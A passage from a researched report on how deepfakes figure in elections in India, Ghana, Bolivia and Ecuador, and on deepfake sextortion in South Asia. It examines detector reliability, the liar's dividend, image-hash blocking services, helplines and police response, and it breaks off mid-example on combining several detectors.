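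In the Indian cases that BOOM describes, the tools generally gave clear results. In 2026, the commercial detector Hive rated a fake CCTV image of a former BJP politician at a rival party's office 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Google's SynthID check recognised two fake pictures of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, one of which still had a visible Gemini logo. But published fact-checks probably overstate how well the tools work, because organisations are less likely to publish cases they can't resolve.

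Audio is harder to check. Days before Delhi voted in May 2024, a recording of a supposed phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the popular YouTuber Dhruv Rathee spread on social media. In it, Maliwal described being assaulted at the Delhi chief minister's residence, an allegation she had really made. BOOM ran the recording through two Indian detectors, Itisaar and Contrails, and both classified it as AI-generated.

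WITNESS's experts had more difficulty with what seems to be the same recording, a purported call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer. According to anlen and Wojciak, overlapping voices hindered detection. They also warn that mixing real and cloned voices can lead a detector to misclassify a whole recording.

A case from Ghana shows how little time fact-checkers can have before a vote. On 3 December 2024, four days before the presidential election, an audio clip appeared on Facebook and YouTube in which Mahamudu Bawumia, the ruling party's candidate, seemed to insult voters. It was on TikTok by the next day. On 5 December, a coalition of Ghanaian fact-checkers judged the clip AI-generated in Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio claiming Bawumia described Ghanaians as gullible AI-generated* (2024). Even this quick response left two days in which people could hear the clip without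 a correction. The American fact-checker PolitiFact also rated the claim false, but its article cites the election result, so it came out after the vote.

The Ghanaian coalition compared the clip, which was apparently in English, with five of Bawumia's speeches. According to Dubawa, it noticed unnatural changes in pitch and a more polished accent than usual. A voice detector from the company Hiya rated the clip 80% likely to be a deepfake. These separate clues all suggested that the clip was fake, but none is conclusive alone, since people speak differently in private than on a stage, and a score of 80% doesn't mean that four out of five clips with that score are fake.

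### Leaked calls in Bolivia

Leaked conversations were often used as attacks around Bolivia's August 2025 election. Wojciak and anlen list suspected Spanish-language fakes of a former president, former ministers and the businessman Marcelo Claure.

In an alleged WhatsApp conversation, former Bolivian president Evo Morales seemed to be planning to disrupt the election. WITNESS's experts had only a copy re-recorded from another device. Detectors miss many more fakes in such copies, so a "no AI found" result would be weak evidence that the conversation was real. The detectors were also less accurate because their training data lacked Bolivian Spanish.

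A linguist's native knowledge of Spanish helped more. The linguist examined the speech rhythms and grammar of a Morales recording, possibly the same one, and helped confirm that it was authentic.

One team made an AI clone of Claure's voice and compared it with a leaked recording in which he seemed to discuss his influence over Bolivian media. This can show whether the recording resembles the clone or his real voice. But the method needs plenty of genuine speech to copy, which is available for a famous businessman but often not for a candidate in a small town. Wojciak and anlen don't report the result or how long any of the Bolivian analyses took.

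Another recording seemed to come from the prison cell of Luis Fernando Camacho, the governor of Santa Cruz. An Argentine outlet published it six days before the vote, according to El Día's *Filtración de presunto audio sacude la recta final de la campaña electoral* (2025). It contained criticism of the campaign of Camacho's ally, Samuel Doria Medina. The fact-checking organisation Bolivia Verifica had two international teams examine what was apparently the same recording. They found possible cuts but no sign of AI, according to a summary in Ground News' *Camacho's audio criticizing Doria Medina has no traces of AI*.

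A detector that looks only for AI would pass a genuine recording that someone had cut to change its meaning. In May 2026, a Bolivian deputy minister played journalists an apparently new recording of Evo Morales. Bolivia Verifica found the original, a genuine recording from June 2025, and showed that the clip consisted of rearranged pieces of it, according to Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales*.

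### A fake news anchor in Ecuador

On 16 November 2025, Ecuadorians voted on four proposals from President Daniel Noboa, including one to allow foreign military bases. Around that time, WITNESS's experts examined an AI video of a news anchor discussing the referendum. Wojciak and anlen call it one of the most convincing AI news videos the team had seen, with complicated camera movements, consistent lighting and believable gestures.

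They present it as an example of newer video generators overtaking detection, but don't say what each tool found, where the video first appeared or how long the analysis took. Voters rejected all four proposals, according to International IDEA's *Ecuador* (2025), but we can't infer the video's influence from that result without knowing who saw it or which side it favoured.

Fake presenters were already familiar in Ecuador. *Deepfakes en las elecciones ecuatorianas de 2025* (2025) describes one, supposedly from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, who appeared during the presidential election earlier that year. An invented presenter is harder to refute than a fake politician because there may be no real person who can deny saying the words.

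### The liar's dividend

A politician can also benefit from deepfakes without making one, by dismissing a real recording as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend, and it exists because voters know that convincing fakes are possible. A denial that supporters don't believe can still give them enough doubt to ignore the recording.

At a campaign event in 2024, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the vice-presidential candidate of Ghana's ruling New Patriotic Party, promised small-scale miners that the government would return all the excavators it had seized. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. A video of the speech went viral within minutes, and his campaign team quickly called it a doctored fake.

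Journalists had good reason to think the recording was real, because they found several videos from different angles with the same words in each. But the denial persisted, and one attempt to settle the matter made things worse. A sign-language interpreter had stood beside Opoku Prempeh on the stage, so the broadcaster GHOne asked two other interpreters what the signs meant, and they gave different answers.

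GHOne then turned to WITNESS, where four expert teams found no evidence of AI manipulation. According to Agunwa and Cobbinah, the teams relied mainly on the content of the footage, since no generator at the time could make a whole body speak and gesture in perfect sync from several angles. That argument was sound in 2024 but will weaken as video generators improve. The candidate's team went quiet after the findings, though this doesn't show how many voters heard about them.

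Agunwa and Cobbinah report that a third of the cases people sent to WITNESS's response force in 2024 involved politicians dismissing real material as AI-generated. The force receives only the hard cases that people escalate, but the share suggests that false denials take up a lot of scarce expert time.

The same tactic works without any mention of AI. Ghanaian newsrooms began stamping "FAKE NEWS" on forged news cards, and party supporters copied the stamp and put it on unfavourable cards whether or not they were true. GHOne responded by adding recordings of politicians' words to its own cards. That made false quotes harder to spread, but it offers less protection against a politician who claims the recording is AI-generated.

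It can be hard to tell a liar's dividend from an honest denial. At least a dozen leaked recordings attributed to Fernando Cerimedo, a former adviser to President Rodrigo Paz, circulated in Bolivia between August and October 2026 (Mendoza, *Dos meses de audios bajo sospecha*, 2026). Cerimedo says the voice isn't his. One of his lawyers said the recordings are deepfakes even though they lack the robotic tone that some checking tools look for (eju.tv, *Cerimedo dice que no son sus audios; su defensa anuncia pericia internacional*, 2026). Paz said that with AI "one no longer knows" and left the question to the courts (Erbol, *Paz deja a la justicia verificar audios del caso Cerimedo*, 2026).

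He may well be the victim of fake recordings, or he may be benefiting from the "liar's dividend" by dismissing real ones as fake. The public has little way of knowing which until someone publishes a convincing analysis.

### Why it is harder to prove that a recording is real

A checker can expose a fake with one good piece of evidence, such as a watermark, the original video or a sixth finger. No single observation proves that something is real, because a very good fake would also have no visible flaws.

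Compression makes this imbalance worse. Take the DINOv3 image detector from the messaging-app tests. On images that had been through the apps, it caught about 70% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 2% of the real ones. Suppose a fact-checker initially thinks that a disputed image is equally likely to be real or fake:

- If the detector flags the image, the chance that it is fake rises from 50% to 97%, which is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.02).
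- If the detector passes it, the chance that it is fake falls only to 23%, which is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.98).

An image that the same tool flags as fake almost certainly is, but an image it passes still has almost a one-in-four chance of being fake. A politician's claim that the detector missed a fake is therefore plausible, even when the politician is lying.

Ruling out AI also doesn't establish who is speaking or whether the recording was edited. Fact-checkers in Georgia asked WITNESS whether a leaked call was AI-generated and whether the speaker was really the senior clergyman he seemed to be. A human impersonator would leave no trace of AI, and neither would an editor who reversed the meaning of a sentence by cutting the word "not".

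Experts therefore need other evidence to show that a recording is authentic, such as footage from another angle, witnesses, the original file, or a voice comparison. They also need to know the local language and context. WITNESS's experts said several times that they lacked this knowledge and had to rely solely on the tools' results, which left them unable to spot possible errors.

A recording with many witnesses, like the excavator speech, is easier to verify than a secret recording of a private conversation, which has no crowd or second camera to check it against. The person who made the secret recording may also be afraid to come forward. Yet secret recordings are the most likely to reveal corruption. A digital signature made by the phone would help verify them, but few people in Ghana or Bolivia own a phone that adds one.

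### Did election deepfakes matter less than people feared?

The low counts are not the only reason to think AI-generated content mattered less. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* argues that the difficult part of political propaganda has always been getting false content to people and persuading them, not making it. The BJP already had a huge network of WhatsApp groups and people who produced material for them, so AI added little to what it could do.

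Garimella told the news site Context that during the 2024 election, fact-checkers had already debunked 40% of the viral content people were forwarding, many times, and it kept spreading. If crude fakes keep spreading after being debunked, better ones may not make much difference.

anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, replies that the relief about 2024 misses the point. Detection tools were failing in the places that most needed them. In Cambodia, for example, some tools couldn't analyse a leaked recording of a former prime minister because they didn't support Khmer. If checkers can't identify a fake, it won't appear in a count of fakes.

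Fact-checkers may have missed some deepfakes, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that most election falsehoods were made in other ways. BOOM identified 12 AI fakes among its 258 cases in 2024. If it missed another 12, the AI share would rise to about 9%. For AI fakes to have made up half the cases, BOOM's checkers would have had to recognise only 12 out of 129, which is hard to believe, particularly since 111 of the cases were old or unrelated footage.

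A bigger problem is that the counts miss fakes that never reached a fact-checker. Outsiders see messages from private WhatsApp groups only when members choose to share them. In Ecuador Chequea's *Radiografía de la desinformación electoral en Ecuador* (2025), Ecuadorian fact-checkers also describe areas where false claims spread widely on closed platforms.

Garimella's study is valuable because its data came from inside such groups. It produced the village collection mentioned at the start, which had fewer than a dozen AI-made items. About 400 people donated data from more than 1,000 groups, and Garimella examined the most forwarded items by hand. One of the AI-made items was a set of images of a supposed new railway station in the city of Ayodhya.

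This makes it unlikely that closed groups in those villages were full of viral deepfakes at the time. But the data is from August to October 2023, half a year before the election, and the volunteers weren't a representative sample. A person checking by hand could also miss a good voice clone, and the method left out anything people had sent to only a few groups.

That last gap matters because AI is good at making many versions of a message for small audiences. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, also found that deceptive deepfakes were less common in 2024 than researchers had expected. It reports that people used AI in ways that a focus on deepfakes misses, such as tailoring messages to narrow groups and rewording the same post many times so that it seems to come from different people. Deepfake detectors would not be suitable for detecting much of this activity.

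The counts also leave out the liar's dividend. Opoku Prempeh's speech was real, so it isn't counted as an AI fake, but the idea of deepfakes clearly affected how people argued about it.

The sceptics were right about the volume of fakes in 2024, but their evidence is getting old. One reason for the low numbers was the cost of making good fakes in languages such as Hindi, and voice generators now cover many of these languages. The 12% shares in Bihar and Bangladesh fit a gradual increase better than a sudden surge. The reply from WITNESS shows convincingly that checkers miss some cases, but it can't show how many.

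Neither side has measured whether fakes changed votes. Election results can be misleading evidence, as in Bangladesh. Of the 72 AI cases in the study that Global Voices describes, 47 targeted the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won in a landslide. The fakes may not have worked, or people may have attacked the party because it was already far ahead, and the fakes may have reduced its margin.

Measuring a fake's effect on votes would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see it before voting. India votes in phases, so if a fake spread widely between two phases, researchers could compare how support changed in areas that voted just before and just after it spread. They would still need to rule out the effects of other news from the same days and have some idea of who had seen the fake, which they can't observe in closed messaging groups.

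### Warnings about 2027

Seven Indian states are due to vote in 2027, and intelligence officials expect a deepfake threat, especially in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur. According to Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, one official predicted that hostile groups now making five to ten deepfake videos of politicians a day would make at least 100 to 150 a day as the elections approach. The officials expect WhatsApp forwards and cloned-voice calls to target rural voters in particular.

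These warnings come from unnamed officials, no published evidence supports them, and the predictions for 2024 were far too high. But the predicted numbers would be a serious problem for fact-checkers if they came true. BOOM published about three fact-checks a day in 2025 across all subjects. On the busiest day of Bangladesh's election period, nine organisations together checked a little over 70 political claims, most of which needed no deepfake analysis.

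## What protects people from deepfake sextortion, and where is it missing?

Sextortion is a threat to spread sexual images of someone, real or fake, unless they pay or comply. Blackmailers can now make a fake from an ordinary social media photo, so people who have never taken or sent an intimate picture can become victims too. For victims, getting the images removed and finding someone who will help matter more than detecting whether AI made them. Victims in Pakistan and India often struggle to do either, and the services that block known images don't work inside WhatsApp chats.

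This change makes the usual safety advice less effective. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that UNICEF considers teaching children about the risks of sharing sexual images still important but no longer enough. StopVAW's *India* reports that some women in India now avoid cameras or replace their profile pictures with illustrations. That gives blackmailers less material, but it also pushes women out of public life.

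### Strangers, debt collectors and classmates

Financial sextortion of teenagers usually starts with a stranger who wants money quickly. WeProtect Global Alliance's *What's happening with AI?*, a guide for young people, warns that offenders may use real or fake images to demand money or more photos. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) reports that some blackmailers also threaten to reveal a boy's sexual orientation or make false claims about it.

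Collectors for some lending apps use fake sexual images to shame borrowers. The app copies the contacts and photos on a borrower's phone, and the collectors send the fakes to relatives and colleagues. Many of the fakes are simple photo edits. A 2023 BBC investigation linked at least 60 suicides in India to abuse by such apps, a count that includes harassment without fake images. Blocking the collector does little good, because the collector already has the relatives' phone numbers.

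Partners, former partners and classmates may want control or revenge more than money. In the 21 countries UNICEF's report covers, children already knew the offender in 57% of cases of technology-facilitated sexual abuse. But those cases range from unwanted sexual pictures to blackmail, and deepfakes may follow a different pattern. NWMI, a network of women in the Indian media, cites a 2025 report on cases from an Indian helpline. In many of those cases, the victim and offender had no connection in real life. The report found that 92% of the women who reported deepfake abuse were ordinary women, not celebrities.

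### How many children report it?

The best figures come from Disrupting Harm, a research project by UNICEF, the police organisation INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. In 2024 and 2025, the project surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of nine countries. It asked whether someone had used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them in the past year and, separately, whether someone had threatened to share sexual images or videos of them. These are UNICEF's results for five of the countries.

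| Country | AI-made sexual images of them | Threats to share sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 0.6% |

UNICEF estimates that people used AI to make sexual images of 1.1 million children in the nine countries in one year. UNICEF's earlier statement, *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), gave a figure of 1.2 million for 11 countries.

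Neither column counts deepfake sextortion, because the threats may involve real images and someone can make a fake without demanding anything. *Disrupting Harm in Pakistan* (ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF, 2026) found that 12 of the 1,012 children reported an AI-made image and six reported a threat to share images. At least half of those 12 children therefore reported no such threat.

The Pakistani percentage corresponds to about 280,000 children, but it is based on only 12 cases, so the true number could plausibly be between about 160,000 and 490,000. Children may also not know that a fake exists, or may not want to tell a researcher. UNICEF warns against ranking countries by these surveys because a low figure may reflect stigma as much as safety.

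None of the nine countries is in Africa or South-East Asia. The project surveyed 12 countries in those regions earlier, mostly in 2020 and 2021, but didn't ask about AI. In those surveys, 14.1% of children in the Philippines and 7.3% in Kenya said someone had shared sexual images of them without permission. The question didn't separate real images from fake ones, and most of the children answered before AI image generators were widely available.

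According to StopVAW, about 10% of the cases reported to a nationwide Indian helpline involved AI-manipulated images, often used for blackmail or public shaming. This figure covers only people who asked for help, so it can't show how common the abuse is in India.

### When knowing the truth doesn't help

In Disrupting Harm, a judge in Pakistan describes a girl whose blackmailer took her pictures from Instagram and TikTok, used them to create fake sexual content, and threatened to share it unless she met a sexual demand. She knew without a detector that the images were fake. She needed him to stop, and she needed the people around her not to punish her if he shared them.

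The threat can work even when the picture is real and innocent. In another Pakistani case, a blackmailer had an ordinary photo of a girl and a boy at a birthday party and threatened to send it to her parents. She told a justice professional that her home was very strict, and she was so frightened that she considered suicide. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF say offenders exploit shame (*sharam*) and family honour (*izzat*). A detector that correctly classified the birthday photo as real would not have helped her and might have made things worse.

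A fake picture can be as dangerous as a real one. In November 2023, relatives in Kohistan, a remote and conservative part of northern Pakistan, killed an 18-year-old woman after photos of her with a man spread on social media. Police said someone had doctored the photos. As far as anyone has reported, this was not sextortion, and the editing may not have involved AI. But the case shows that a threat to publish a fake can put someone's life at risk, and that a forensic finding is of little use if it comes too late.

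Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images*, which studied abuse in Pakistan and among Pakistanis abroad, gives more examples of ordinary images that become dangerous, such as a photo of a woman without a hijab or a video of dancing at a wedding. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, describes a 32-year-old woman whose former husband shared private photos of her. None was nude or sexual, and one showed her in a sleeveless dress, but she said their release had changed her life.

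These cases support the argument that detection does little against sextortion. The argument is weaker where people would side with the victim if they knew the picture was fake. A school, an employer or a worried parent may change their mind after an expert explains what happened.

An unreliable detector is a risky way to persuade them, though. The DINOv3 image detector from the messaging-app tests missed about 30% of the fakes that had passed through apps. If it performed the same way on sexual images, it would label the fake as real for about three in ten victims who used it to prove their innocence. The original photo used to make the fake would be much more convincing, and victims may be able to find it on their own profile.

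### Where detection still helps

Forensic evidence may help victims whom police would otherwise ignore. The interviews in ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's study suggest that Pakistani police tend to dismiss digital evidence in favour of physical or forensic evidence. An expert report explaining how someone altered a picture might be harder to dismiss than a screenshot. But the messages, account details and any payment records are more useful for finding the blackmailer.

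Investigators also need to know whether a sexual image of a child shows real abuse. UNICEF notes that AI-made images make this harder to determine and can delay help for real children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material—What's the Harm?* (2025) links such images to the grooming, coercion and extortion of children, so police can't ignore the fakes.

A false positive is particularly dangerous in this work because police who think a real image is fake might stop looking for a child who is still being abused. In most tests on skin tone, detectors wrongly flagged real faces as fake more often when the skin was darker. Those tests didn't use abuse images, but they are a good reason not to close a case in Kenya or Pakistan because of a detector's score.

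Platforms can use automatic detection to find a new fake before anyone reports it. The most useful tool for this is often one that recognises sexual content, whether or not AI made it. If the person in the picture didn't consent to its publication, a moderator doesn't need to establish how it was made before taking it down.

### How image matching works

Image-matching services let people block a picture without showing it to anyone. StopNCII is for adults. SWGfL, the British charity that runs it, describes roughly these steps:

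1. The victim selects the picture or video, and software on their own device turns it into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint.
2. StopNCII receives the hash and shares it with participating companies. The picture stays on the device.
3. The companies look for pictures with a matching hash on their services.
4. If a match also meets a company's own policy requirements, it goes to moderation, and the company may remove it.

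Unlike the hashes in Content Credentials, these have to survive small changes to a picture. For photos, StopNCII uses a method called PDQ, which Meta made public in 2019. PDQ shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version and calculates 256 weights that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each weight above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The usual rule is

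match if at most 31 of the 256 digits differ.

Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits on average, so accidental matches are rare. Compression mostly preserves the broad patterns, so a photo sent through WhatsApp will usually still match if someone later posts it on Instagram. Heavy cropping can prevent a match.

Children can use *Take It Down*, a similar service from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The center says the service's hashes identify exact copies. If platforms match only exact copies, a compressed version could go undetected.

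| | StopNCII | Take It Down |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults | People who were under 18 in the picture, in any country |
| Companies or services taking part | Include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Bumble and Bing; Google announced in 2025 that it would join | Include Facebook and Instagram |
| What the person needs | The picture or video on their device | The picture or video on their device |
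| Encrypted WhatsApp chats | Not covered | Not covered |

The company names in the table come from Engadget's *TikTok and Bumble join anti-revenge-porn initiative*, Hickman's *Microsoft partners with StopNCII to tackle intimate imagery abuse* and Bloomberg's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). Those for Take It Down come from Davis's *New Updates to Help Prevent the Spread of Young People's Intimate Images* (2023).

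StopNCII accepts deepfakes, as Hickman notes, so a victim who has the picture can use its hash to block further copies. But the blackmailer can make a new picture, and Bloomberg points out that the old hash won't catch a different image.

Many victims of deepfakes won't have the file, because a blackmailer can describe a fake without sending it, or threaten to make one. Registering the ordinary photo used to make the fake wouldn't help, because the fake may look quite different from it and a normal portrait doesn't break the platforms' rules.

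NCMEC's instructions also suit real photos better than fakes. NCMEC tells children to use the device that took the pictures and not to download anything just to submit it. A fake is on the victim's phone only if somebody sent it there. NCMEC directs people who can't access the original device to its separate reporting line, the CyberTipline. Keeping the picture can also be dangerous, particularly for children who share a phone with their parents.

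### The gap inside WhatsApp

Neither service can check a picture inside an encrypted chat, because WhatsApp's servers can't decrypt it. NCMEC states this limit on its site. The limit matters a lot in sextortion, because a blackmailer may only need to send a picture to one person, such as the victim's father.

WhatsApp was involved in 29% of the social media cases in UNICEF's surveys of 21 countries. In Pakistan, WhatsApp and Snapchat were the most common platforms, at 39% each. These figures cover every kind of sexual abuse surveyed, not just sextortion, but they suggest that matching doesn't cover one of the main places where children need it.

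Matching can still limit the damage if the blackmailer also posts the picture on Facebook or tags the victim's friends on Instagram. StopNCII has announced that it was protecting 2 million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, so many people had evidently found it useful. But that total counts registered images, not images that platforms blocked. Victims may never learn whether matching worked for them. Take It Down, for example, is anonymous, so NCMEC cannot tell a child that a platform has found a match.

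Language is a smaller technical problem here than it is for voice detectors, because a picture's hash doesn't depend on language, but people still have to understand the instructions. Meta said in a February 2024 update to Davis's announcement that it had worked with NCMEC to offer Take It Down in more languages. The human support behind the services is more limited. NCMEC offers a US freephone number and directs people in the United States to its mental health services, while SWGfL refers people in the UK to its Revenge Porn Helpline, so a girl in rural Sindh may be able to submit a hash but have nobody to call for support.

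### Reporting forms

Victims can also report a picture directly to the platform. For *Mapping the Burden* (2026), Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They found it confusing, burdensome and potentially retraumatising. Most platforms left a reported picture visible while they reviewed it, and some reporting options hid it only from the person who reported it. Crockett advises StopNCII, which would benefit from more hash sharing, but others can easily check the design problems the paper describes.

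The study left out WhatsApp and looked at the forms from an adult's point of view. Its legal background is also American, including a law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images. The study probably understates the difficulty for someone who doesn't read English well or whose complaint depends on local context.

For *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and activists in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. Participants said moderation fails systematically in South Asian languages. Workshops can't measure how often this happens, but the participants deal with the failures. A moderator who can't read the caption or threat beside a picture may not see what is wrong with the picture.

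The problem is worse for pictures that aren't explicit. Chayn argues that most laws, moderation systems and reporting tools are built on the assumption that image abuse is sexual. If a blackmailer fakes a photo of himself with his arm around a woman, she may find no suitable category on the reporting form. Hash matching won't help either, because platforms remove a matched picture only if it breaks their rules.

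Even professionals struggle with these rules. *Teaching an LLM to Read Platform Policies for Child Safety* (2026), by the Indian technology group Tattle, explains that an Indian caseworker has to search hundreds of pages of frequently changing policies to decide which one a picture violates. Finding the right reporting route can take days. Tattle is testing whether a language model can speed this up. This modest use of AI may help victims sooner than a better deepfake detector would.

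An Indian officer told Deccan Chronicle that most platforms lack a fast route for reporting intimate images. Victims in India can appeal to a government-run committee if a platform doesn't act, but an appeal takes time, and a blackmailer may give them only hours to comply.

### Helplines in local languages

Unlike a form, a helpline can work out which threat is most urgent and stay in contact afterwards. India's Meri Trustline is one of the better examples. RATI Foundation's *Meri Trustline* describes free help by phone, WhatsApp and email, including with removing deepfakes and contacting the police. WhatsApp access is important because the threat may have arrived there.

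Children can also report sexual images through the helpline without searching for the right form. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Meri Trustline*, a counsellor sends the child a secure, single-use link. The child uses it to submit images or web addresses to analysts at the foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse material. This helps with images on websites, but it can't remove a copy from a relative's phone.

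In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation's helpline recorded 3,012 new cases in 2025, according to The News. Of these, 159 involved minors, a 28% rise. Even if all 159 had involved AI-made sexual images, they would represent fewer than one in 1,700 of the roughly 280,000 children in the survey estimate. The two figures cover slightly different ages and periods, but that can't explain such a large gap.

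In the 21 countries covered by UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026), child victims reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%. The most common reason for staying silent was not knowing where to go or whom to tell. Advertising a helpline in the languages children speak could therefore help more of them, if the helpline has enough staff to answer.

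### When victims go to the police

Police can arrest the blackmailer, which neither a platform nor a helpline can do, but victims often have trouble getting police to act. Equality Now (2025) reports that police in India often delay registering or refuse to register a first information report, the document that starts a criminal investigation.

In an Indian case that lasted five years, a man used a real woman's identity to build a sexualised online persona with AI-made images, and media outlets spread it without checking. Police arrested him in July 2025, but by then pornographic websites had listed the woman's name, and she withdrew from public life, according to the Pulitzer Center. The case shows how long a fake can circulate before anyone stops the person behind it, though it involved impersonation and not necessarily extortion.

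In Pakistan, distance also makes reporting harder. The Digital Rights Foundation's helpline refers 79% of cyber harassment cases to the national cybercrime agency, according to IANS (2026). But 892 of the complaints the helpline received in 2025 came from cities where the agency has no office, The News reports. A teenager who has to explain a long journey to her parents can't easily keep the complaint private.

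Going to the police can also spread the pictures further. People interviewed for ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's study described officers circulating sexual images within police networks and showing them to colleagues who had no need to see them. None of the Pakistani children who reported sexual abuse in the survey had gone to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and their caution is understandable given those accounts. The law also doesn't clearly cover every AI-made image.

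The same study found that support from family makes it much easier for children to speak up and report abuse. Blackmailers rely on children being too afraid of their parents to ask for help. Parents who know that someone can fake such a picture, and who blame the blackmailer, take away much of his power. But knowing about deepfakes wouldn't have helped the girl in the birthday photo, because that picture was real and she needed parents who wouldn't punish her for standing next to a boy.

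## Who checks a suspected fake, and with what tools?

A suspected fake usually reaches a local journalist or fact-checker first. They can look for the original recording, try free online detectors, or send the clip to specialists such as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit or WITNESS's response force. The specialists have better tools and more experience, but they can't give a reliable answer in many of the hard cases they receive.

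### Looking for the original

In January 2026, a video circulated that seemed to show Surinder Choudhary, the deputy chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, calling Prime Minister Modi an agent of the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence service. CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary’s Remarks on PM Modi* (2026) traced the footage to a genuine media interview. The Indian group then ran the audio through Aurigin, an online detector, which rated the voice partly AI-generated. The interview is stronger evidence than the detector's rating, because anyone can watch it and hear what he said.

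Fact-checkers seem to use source verification more often than AI detectors. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, an automated tally of published fact-checks, attributes 1,268 of them to source verification and 274 to AI detection tools. These numbers are rough because the fact-checks were sorted automatically. The same tally lists 648 false claims aimed at South Asia and 30 aimed at Africa, a gap that probably has more to do with where fact-checkers publish than with where fakes spread.

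Indicator reports that a journalist can also ask Google's Gemini app to look for Content Credentials and the SynthID watermark. This takes little effort, but a picture sent through WhatsApp rarely has any credentials left.

The length of a clip matters when there is no original to find. Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the Indian fact-checking organisation Factly, says existing detectors can't give conclusive proof for videos shorter than ten seconds, and that such clips are becoming more common. He says in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that he often recognises a fake by its body language, its added sound or how brazen its content is. An experienced editor's instinct may well be right most of the time, but it is hard to publish as evidence.

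### Free detectors can make things worse

In March 2021, Myanmar's military broadcast a video in which Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon, accused Aung San Suu Kyi of taking bribes. Many viewers suspected a deepfake, and online detectors flagged it as one. The video was real, as anlen and Wojciak note. He may have been speaking under pressure, which a deepfake detector can't test for.

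In the Mexican case, free detectors gave conflicting results on a picture that seemed to show President Andrés Manuel López Obrador posing with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. anlen argues that these results were worse than no answer because they added to the public's confusion.

Small changes to a file can also reverse a detector's result. anlen and Wojciak describe an online detector that correctly labelled an AI-generated image as fake, then labelled it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution. A journalist who receives only the cropped copy cannot know that the detector would have labelled the full image as fake.

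Some tools are free, while others charge per check or by subscription. anlen and Wojciak don't give prices, but they report that some free or cheap tools became more expensive after attracting many users, which is a particular problem for small newsrooms that rely on them. Paying doesn't guarantee a reliable result. People may hesitate to upload sensitive recordings if a tool doesn't explain how long it keeps files.

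Northwestern University in the United States has offered journalists a free alternative, the Global Online Deepfake Detection System, since July 2024. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) list Agence France-Presse, the BBC, CNN and the New York Times among its users. The outlets they name are all based in Europe or North America, though the researchers say journalists around the world have used the system.

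### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

People in India can forward a suspicious recording to a WhatsApp tipline run by the Deepfakes Analysis Unit. The unit is part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance (MCA), a group of Indian fact-checkers, media outlets and technology organisations. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced the project in *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024). The tipline opened in March 2024, less than a month before India's general election began.

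The Unit's head explains the procedure in Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*:

1. A bot asks the user for the audio or video. The Unit doesn't take images.
2. Staff review the file. If they suspect that any part of it involves AI, they run several detectors, some from partner companies and some free.
3. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the Unit sends the file to outside forensic and detection experts.
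4. The Unit writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who asked.

The bot also offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on how to spot fakes, though guidance in a language doesn't show how well the detectors handle it. The Unit relies on its partners, which included 12 media organisations in 2024, for translation and knowledge of regional rumours. TimesTech's *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted resource to combat AI-generated misinformation* reports seven detection and forensics partners.

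Raina wrote in August 2024 that the Unit had reviewed "hundreds" of different files, mostly videos. Many were real footage with a synthetic soundtrack, and full deepfakes were less common. The Unit found these soundtracks hard to identify as synthetic when someone had mixed in music or background noise. A year later, Raina still considered audio the more urgent problem for Indian fact-checkers, according to *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (Singh, 2025).

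The Unit's reports can lead to action against the people making fakes. It passed cases to ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning, and ElevenLabs banned a series of users. This is one of the few examples of a correct detection leading to a clear practical result, but it works only when the fake was made with the tools of a company that cooperates.

Neither Raina nor the other accounts give a typical waiting time. The technology group Tattle has prepared the Unit's records for public release, which may provide more exact figures on the cases. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) mentions that some files were hard to classify because the detection tools gave conflicting results. Researchers who use the records will also need to account for the Unit's narrow definition of "deepfake", which doesn't necessarily include, for example, an AI-made video of someone who agreed to it.

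### Does it help to ask several detectors?

Requiring three tools to agree can greatly reduce false alarms, but only if the tools make different mistakes. Suppose the Unit ran five detectors on the thousand forwarded clips from the earlier example, 20 of which are fake, and the detectors' errors were independent.

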